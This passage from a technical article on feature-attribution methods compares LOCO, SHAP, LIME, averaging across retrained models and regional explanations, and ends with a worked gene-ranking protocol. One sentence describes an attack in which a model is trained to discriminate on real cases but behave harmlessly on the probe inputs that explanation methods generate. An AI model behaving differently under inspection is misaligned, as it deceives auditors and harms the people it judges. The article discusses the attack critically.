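Leave-one-covariate-in (LOCI) compares a model trained on one feature alone with a constant prediction, so it measures what the feature predicts by itself. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) retrains the model without the feature and measures how much the error grows:

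$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error, $Y$ is the true outcome and $f_{-j}$ is the model retrained without feature $j$. Permutation importance, which the cancer study used, needs no retraining.

The laboratory example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the outcome equals $s$, with a variance of 1, and the drift has a variance of 9. With squared error and the best possible models, the measures are:

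| Measure | Question | Reading $x_1$ | Blank $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCI | Does it predict the outcome by itself? | 0.1 | 0 |
| LOCO | Does it add to the other feature? | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Permutation importance | How much does this model's error grow when its values are shuffled? | 20 | 18 |

LOCI correctly shows that the blank has no predictive value by itself, and LOCO correctly shows that it is very valuable alongside the reading. Permutation importance is many times larger than the outcome's variance because shuffling combines one day's reading with another day's drift, which never happens in the laboratory.

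Permutation importance can be high for features unrelated to the outcome. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model had learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two nearly identical features, both unrelated to the outcome. The two parts nearly cancelled in the unshuffled data, but they no longer did when either feature was shuffled, so both features appeared important.

Ewald and colleagues also compared permutation importance and LOCO on a random forest that predicted daily bicycle rentals, and the two measures ranked the features differently. They conclude that the features LOCO identified, such as the season and the weather, add information that the other features don't provide, while those that permutation importance ranked highest may only share information with other features. A user can therefore explain the disagreement in terms of the data. But an estimate from 731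 days will hardly ever be exactly zero, so a positive LOCO value needs a statistical test before it counts as evidence.

Ewald and colleagues review several ways to quantify this uncertainty. Researchers should compute importance on data not used to train the model, since pure noise can look important on the training data. They can retrain the model on different samples to get a confidence interval that includes variation between models. They can also shuffle the outcomes, retrain and recompute the importance many times to see what values arise by chance. Testing 1,000 irrelevant genes at the 5% level will flag about 50 of them, so the analysis also needs to correct for multiple tests. The R package *xplainfi* (2026) combines feature importance with statistical inference.

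These measures also have limits. The guarantees for LOCI and LOCO assume the best possible model, and nobody can be sure of having found it. Like the ROAR test, LOCO gives values near zero to two genes that carry the same information. With squared error, a feature that affects only the spread of the outcomes, and not their average, gets a zero even though the association is real. Ewald and colleagues note that an ordinary test of association, without any machine-learning model, may be enough to tell whether one gene predicts the response by itself.

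Freiesleben and colleagues work through a complete analysis of data from Portuguese schools, asking what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. A neural network predicts the mathematics grade from all the available information, and they average its predictions over students with similar Portuguese grades. They calculate one confidence band that accounts for the limited number of students in each average, and a wider band that also accounts for differences between retrained networks. Most of the uncertainty came from differences between the retrained networks. The estimates were precise for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20 and very uncertain outside that range, where there were few students.

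The wider band depends on the untestable assumption that the networks are right on average over possible training sets. It still shows readers where the evidence is weak, unlike a ranked list of SHAP scores.

All of these tools establish associations. Ewald and colleagues point out that symptoms help predict a disease, but treating the symptoms does not cure it. To find out whether gene A influences the drug response, researchers have to change its activity in cells and see whether the response changes, or make causal assumptions that they can defend on other grounds.

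## What makes attributions more stable, and at what cost?

Most remedies for unstable attributions reduce only one source of variation. For example, an analyst who gives SHAP more samples can still get a different ranking after retraining the network.

| What varies | Remedy | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws of the explanation | More samples, or intervals around the scores | Computing time, or a definite order for close scores |
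| The trained model | Averages over many models | An explanation of one particular model |
| The trained model | Only the orderings that all good models share | A complete ranking |
| The target quantity | Separate explanations for regions of the data | One explanation for all cases |
| The target quantity | Training a model on which the methods agree | The original model |

### More samples and intervals for sampling noise

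Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times the computation. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions for Give Me Some Credit with 100 background rows, or about ten seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the rows, the 1,600 rows that reduced top-three disagreement from 49% to 19% would take over two and a half minutes per borrower and 16 days for all 9,000. A bank could spend that long on a disputed application, but hardly on every customer.

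Better sampling has limited benefit. CTE, which picks a representative sample of rows, can reduce the differences in score size, but Hwang and colleagues found its rankings about as unstable as those from random rows. K-means gives more repeatable scores, but they estimate a different quantity.

An analyst can also accept the noise and report its size. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) do this for LIME and KernelSHAP in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* by treating the weighted linear fit inside both methods as a Bayesian regression. The scores stay the same, but each one gets a credible interval, a range that should contain the target score with a stated probability. The interval is wide when there are few altered inputs or the linear model fits them badly.

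They also derive the number of altered inputs needed for a given precision:

$$n = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi \, (w/z)^2}$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of the altered inputs, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Slack and colleagues call $w$ the width of the interval, but in this formula it is half the width. The formula assumes that each feature is absent from a random half of the altered inputs.

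If a small first sample gives $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, scores accurate to ±0.02 take about 770 altered inputs. In the earlier loan example, the scores for savings and loan duration were 0.051 and 0.049, so their intervals stop overlapping only at ±0.001, which takes about 307,000 altered inputs. Reporting the two features as tied takes less computation and loses almost no information.

Slack and colleagues computed the intervals from 100 altered inputs and checked whether they contained reference scores computed from 10,000. The 95% intervals for LIME contained the reference 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the data. Those for KernelSHAP contained it 88 to 98% of the time, but less than 90% on both tabular datasets, where the intervals were therefore somewhat too narrow. For images of a handwritten 4, the number of altered inputs needed ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter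 levels of precision, so any fixed default will be larger than necessary for some images and too small for others.

To save computation, the software can favour altered inputs whose outputs the current linear fit predicts with the least certainty. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanations settled within a couple of hundred runs of the network, compared with over 1,000 for random sampling. The reported 53% average gain in stability is for small changes to the input rather than for reruns.

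Such an interval covers only the error in estimating one target. Changing the baseline can move the score far outside it. *Regional Explanations* argues that even exact Shapley values and LIME scores for independent features cannot reliably detect which features matter locally, and more samples would not help.

### Averaging over retrained models

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, address variation in the training data. Their procedure draws a bootstrap sample, which is a random sample of the cases with replacement, trains a model on it, and computes SHAP scores for the cases left out. It repeats this many times and adds up each feature's absolute scores within each run. The final score of feature $j$ is

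$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1 - P_{0j}) \, \frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the feature scores zero, $m_j$ is the median of its nonzero totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. A feature ranks highly if it contributes often, strongly and steadily.

They tested this on simulated data with 600 cases and 1,000 features, ten of which carried a signal. With either 10 or 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten signal features ranked in the top 12. A single SHAP run put five there (the text gives four, but the listed ranks show five) and gave the strongest signal a score of zero. Single LIME scores put six there, so part of the gap comes from how badly the one SHAP run did. The comparison also lacks a plain average of SHAP scores over the same bootstrap runs, so it can't show whether the formula improves on averaging alone.

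The formula can penalize correlated features. Suppose two genes carry the same signal and each model uses only one of them, so that each gene's total is 10 in half the runs and 0 in the rest. The formula gives each of them 0.5 × 100/5 = 10. An independent gene whose total averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1 gets 25, although its signal is half as strong.

Xiang and colleagues prove that a feature's total is approximately normally distributed under certain conditions, which would justify using few runs. The conditions failed on their leukaemia dataset (72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements) because a few patients can dominate the variance, and they used 500 runs there. The shortcut is therefore least dependable for small samples with many genes, where a single ranking is also least reliable. For the tabular data, they kept the models' random seed fixed, so the result reflects the choice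 of patients but not the random start of training.

DASH, from Caraker and colleagues, averages each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over models trained with different seeds. They recommend at least 25 models to bring rank flips below 1%. For each pair of features, they compute

$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\sigma / \sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference between the two scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models and $M$ is the number of models. If $Z$ is below 1.96, the pair counts as unstable and the features are best reported as tied.

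Whether 25 models are enough depends on the pair of features. Caraker and colleagues also give a minimum of $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true gap. The constant is 1.645 squared, so if the differences are normally distributed, this many models still give the wrong order 5% of the time. A gap of half a standard deviation requires 11 models, and a gap of a tenth requires 271. With 25 models, the chance of a wrong order falls below 1% only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. If two features are interchangeable, no number of models will separate them, which is consistent with the theorem on correlated features.

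The short sample code in their paper changes only XGBoost's seed, which has no effect with the default settings. A user who copied the code would average 25 copies of one model and find every pair perfectly stable.

A tie also doesn't prove that two features are equally important. With five models, a real gap of half a standard deviation gives a typical $Z$ of only 1.1. An average may not describe any of the models behind it, as in the earlier case of (1, 0) and (0, 1). A bank that must explain the decision of the model it used can't replace that model's explanation with an average.

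### Reporting only what all good models share

Averaging attributions across models can also hide disagreement from an accurate model. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on a formula in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. For the chosen input, four networks and the average ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, but the second most accurate network disagreed. Laberge and colleagues would report only statements that hold for every model whose error is below a chosen limit, so they would make no claim about which of the two features ranks higher.

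Nobody can train every such model, so the method calculates the lowest and highest score that each feature can have within the error limit. For linear models, additive models and kernel ridge regression, a formula gives both values. For random forests, the software trains 1,000 trees and considers all forests made of at least $m$ of them, with $m$ large enough to keep every such forest within the limit. The lowest possible score of a feature is then the average of its $m$ lowest scores among the trees. If the highest possible value of one feature's score minus another's is below zero, and both scores are positive, the first feature ranks below the second in all these models.

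The earlier rainfall example shows how much the conclusions depend on the limit. Rainfall was $x_1 + x_2$, and the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.95. If the analyst accepts linear models that leave up to 1% of the variation unexplained, each coefficient can lie anywhere between 0.37 and 1.63. Both stretches of ocean then have a positive coefficient in every accepted model, but which coefficient is larger varies between models. At a limit of 3%, the sign can vary too, because some accepted models give one of the two a negative coefficient.

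Laberge and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS risk scores. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6 out of 10, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3. They trained models to imitate the scores and used Integrated Gradients with the older man as the baseline. In the best-fitting model, both age and race raised the younger man's score. Among models with up to 2% more loss, the sign of the attribution for race varied, while age always raised the score and mattered most. These models use seven features and COMPAS uses 137 factors, so the result shows only that explanations without race are consistent with the data.

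The drawback is that many pairs are left without a conclusion, and their number grows as the limit rises. The guarantee also covers only one type of model at a time, so a statement that holds for every forest could still be false for a neural network with the same accuracy.

### Splitting the data into regions

When methods disagree because they estimate different quantities, averaging over seeds or models doesn't make them agree. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for parts of the data where the model has few interactions, so that Shapley values, pure effects and full effects nearly agree. Herbinger and colleagues extend the idea to disagreement caused by correlated features.

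Their example includes the function $3x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, this function equals 6.

| Method | Scores with all cases as background | Scores with only $x_2 = 1$ as background |
|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | (0, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Shapley value | (3, 3) | (6, 0) |
| Full effect | (6, 6) | (6, 0) |

Within the region where $x_2 = 1$, the function is $3x_1$, so there is no interaction to divide between the features. The scores for $x_2$ are now zero because its influence lies in the split between the regions. A reader who sees the scores without the split would conclude that $x_2$ doesn't matter. The scores also now explain why this case differs from the average case with $x_2 = 1$, rather than from the overall average.

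To find regions in real data, the software computes the model's output for every pair of cases with one feature swapped between them. It tries many ways of dividing the cases in two and keeps the one that leaves the smallest gap between pure and full effects. Then it divides each part again. In a toy model that returns $x_0$ when $x_1$ is at least zero and $x_2$ otherwise, the 2024 program put the split at 0.02, close to the true value of zero.

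Herbinger and colleagues tested their version on hourly bike rentals with ten features. For boosted trees, one split left 30% of the original gap between pure and full effects, two levels of splits left 12% and three levels left 4%. The gap between marginal and conditional versions of the pure effect fell more slowly, to 36%, 16% and 11%. The first splits are easy to understand, because people ride at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. But three levels can produce eight regions, each with its own explanation.

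The approach suits interactions that switch on and off. When an effect changes smoothly, as in $x_1x_2$ with two continuous features, it may need many regions. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues used a sample of 1,000. In a dataset with thousands of genes and 72 patients, the regions would soon contain too few patients to support any explanation.

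Scoring interacting features as one unit also removes their interaction from the comparison. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that interactions between groups cause the disagreement among methods and among tests of faithfulness. Without such interactions, a single explanation is best on all of those tests. In the example, the pair $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores 6 under all three methods, but that score doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

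### Training a model on which the methods agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead changed the model, by rewarding neural networks during training for high correlation between the scores of different explanation methods. According to Laberge and colleagues, the networks tended to become more linear, as one would expect if interactions between features cause the methods to disagree.

However, this agreement is about a new model, so it doesn't show what the original network relied on, and the new model may have lost a real pattern. If the true outcome is $3x_1x_2$, as in the example above, the best linear model predicts zero for every case. SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all correctly give every feature zero attribution in this model, but the model is useless for predicting the outcome.

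The approach is more defensible if the new model predicts as well as the old one on new data and replaces it in use. The new model is then one of several equally good models, chosen because it is easier to explain. But agreement is still weak evidence when the model was trained to produce it, because training can change an explanation without changing the decisions that matter. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real cases but behave harmlessly on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations look fair.

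### Averaging across methods

In *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI*, Pirie proposes AGREE, which combines several methods and gives more weight to the more robust ones. Averaging reduces random error when the methods estimate the same quantity, as two SHAP estimators with the same background data do. Averaging Integrated Gradients over many plausible baselines is also reasonable, because the result can be clearly interpreted as how the case differs from typical ones.

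Averaging attributions from methods that measure different quantities may give a result with no clear meaning. For the function $x_1x_2^2$ at (3, 1), the gradient is (1, 6) and the Shapley value with a zero baseline is (1.5, 1.5), so the mean is (1.25, 3.75). Measuring $x_2$ in centimetres instead of metres reduces its gradient from 6 to 0.06 and changes the mean to (1.25, 0.78), which reverses the ranking. Averaging ranks doesn't solve this, because the gradient's ranking also reverses. Weighting methods by robustness can also favour one that is stable but useless.

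Showing the methods side by side is more informative. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and checking account status on the German Credit dataset. They take this as evidence that the result isn't an artefact of one technique, but not that the relationship is correct or causal. Two of the three methods are versions of SHAP, so this is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent methods.

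### Models that need no separate explanation

A researcher can avoid much of the trouble with an additive model,

$$f(x) = c + h_1(x_1) + \dots + h_d(x_d)$$

in which each curve $h_j$ depends on one feature and the reader can plot it. With the whole dataset as background, SHAP with marginal filling and Integrated Gradients averaged over baselines both give feature $j$ the score $h_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $h_j$. The exact calculation is cheap, so there is no sampling noise either. If such a model predicts as well as a deep network, there is little reason to explain the network instead. If the outcome depends on interactions, the additive model will miss them.

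Retraining a transparent model can still change its attributions, because weight can shift between correlated features as easily as in an opaque one. This happened in the two linear rainfall models. Suppressor variables, such as the blank laboratory sample, can also mislead readers of a transparent model.

Laberge and colleagues tested additive models on the prices of 1,446 houses. They suspected that correlated features would make conflicts worse, so they kept only one feature from any pair with a rank correlation above 0.55. Even so, among models whose error was within about 200 dollars of the lowest, predictions for the cheapest house ranged from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars, and attributions differed on whether its lack of a garage lowered the price. For one of the most expensive houses, overall quality ranked as the most important feature in all of these models.

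### What to report

Readers can judge stability only if they know which choices the authors made. Sarpong and Commey's checklist of July 2026 has ten items:

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| Question | 1. Model and exact output explained; 2. what counts as a feature, and any rescaling or smoothing for display; 3. baseline or background data |
| Method | 4. Replacement for absent features; 5. path or sampling of combinations; 6. axioms that the method satisfies; 7. number of samples, seeds and estimation error |
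| Evidence | 8. Check with randomised weights or labels; 9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; 10. known failures that could apply |

Their two sample reports are each only a short paragraph. One covers Integrated Gradients for an image network, with a blurred baseline and 200 steps along the path. It would also include the error, which was below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The other covers TreeSHAP for a credit model with 1,000 background rows and lists "no sampling error". That is true only for those 1,000 rows, because another draw from the training data would change the scores slightly.

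None of the ten items covers whether the ranking stays the same after retraining or whether anyone confirmed it on new data, so a study could complete the checklist and still publish a list of genes that would change if the network were retrained.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a laboratory has gene activity and drug responses for 300 tumours and can afford to test ten genes in cells. The numbers below are invented.

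The team first writes down that it wants to know which genes a network needs to predict the response, and whether those genes also help predict it in new patients. It decides what result would count against its shortlist of ten genes, such as fewer than half of them improving predictions in a second group of patients. The plan is harder to change later if the team registers it before anyone computes a score.

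Next, the team chooses the target quantity. Since the first question is about the network, the team uses SHAP with marginal filling, all training tumours as background, and the predicted probability of response as the output. It averages the absolute scores over tumours that the network hasn't seen. It groups genes with correlations above 0.9 and gives each group a single score, so that the list doesn't depend on which of those genes a network happens to rely on.

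The team then runs a small pilot to find where the variation comes from. They train five networks on different samples of the tumours, with different seeds, and explain each one three times. Gene A's score has a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs on the same network and 0.02 between networks, so using more SHAP samples would barely help. With 30 networks and three runs each, the average score has a standard error of about 0.0037. Ninety runs on a single network would leave the standard error at 0.02, because repeated runs don't reduce the variation between networks.

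The team also repeats the analysis using only the non-responding tumours as background. This is a different question, so the team reports the results separately and doesn't average them.

| Gene | Average score | Networks with the gene in their top ten | Same, with non-responders as background | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | First under both backgrounds |
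| B | 0.041 | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 | Tied with C |
| C | 0.040 | 26 of 30 | 27 of 30 | Tied with B |
| D | 0.035 | 24 of 30 | 6 of 30 | Depends on the comparison |

If the difference between B and C also has a standard deviation of 0.02 across networks, $Z$ is about 0.3. By the formula of Caraker and colleagues, ordering the two genes would take 1,084 networks, but the laboratory will test both genes whatever their order. The paper gives each average score with its range over the 30 networks. If the genes in places 9 to 14 are tied, the team fills the last two places by a rule from its plan, such as choosing the genes that are cheapest to test or drawing lots, rather than by intuition.

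Before publishing a conflict between two methods, the team compares each method with a run that uses many more samples, as Sarpong and Commey recommend. Otherwise, a difference caused by too few samples could be mistaken for a difference in meaning.

The team then tests the shortlist on data not used to make it, from patients at another hospital. They compute the LOCO value of each gene or group, which measures how much it adds to the prediction beyond the others, and correct for the number of tests. To find out whether the genes also influence the response, the laboratory silences each of the top ten separately in tumour cells and measures the drug's effect. It does the same with ten genes drawn at random from the rest of the list. If silencing the random genes changes the response as often as silencing the top ten, the ranking did not help find genes that influence the response.
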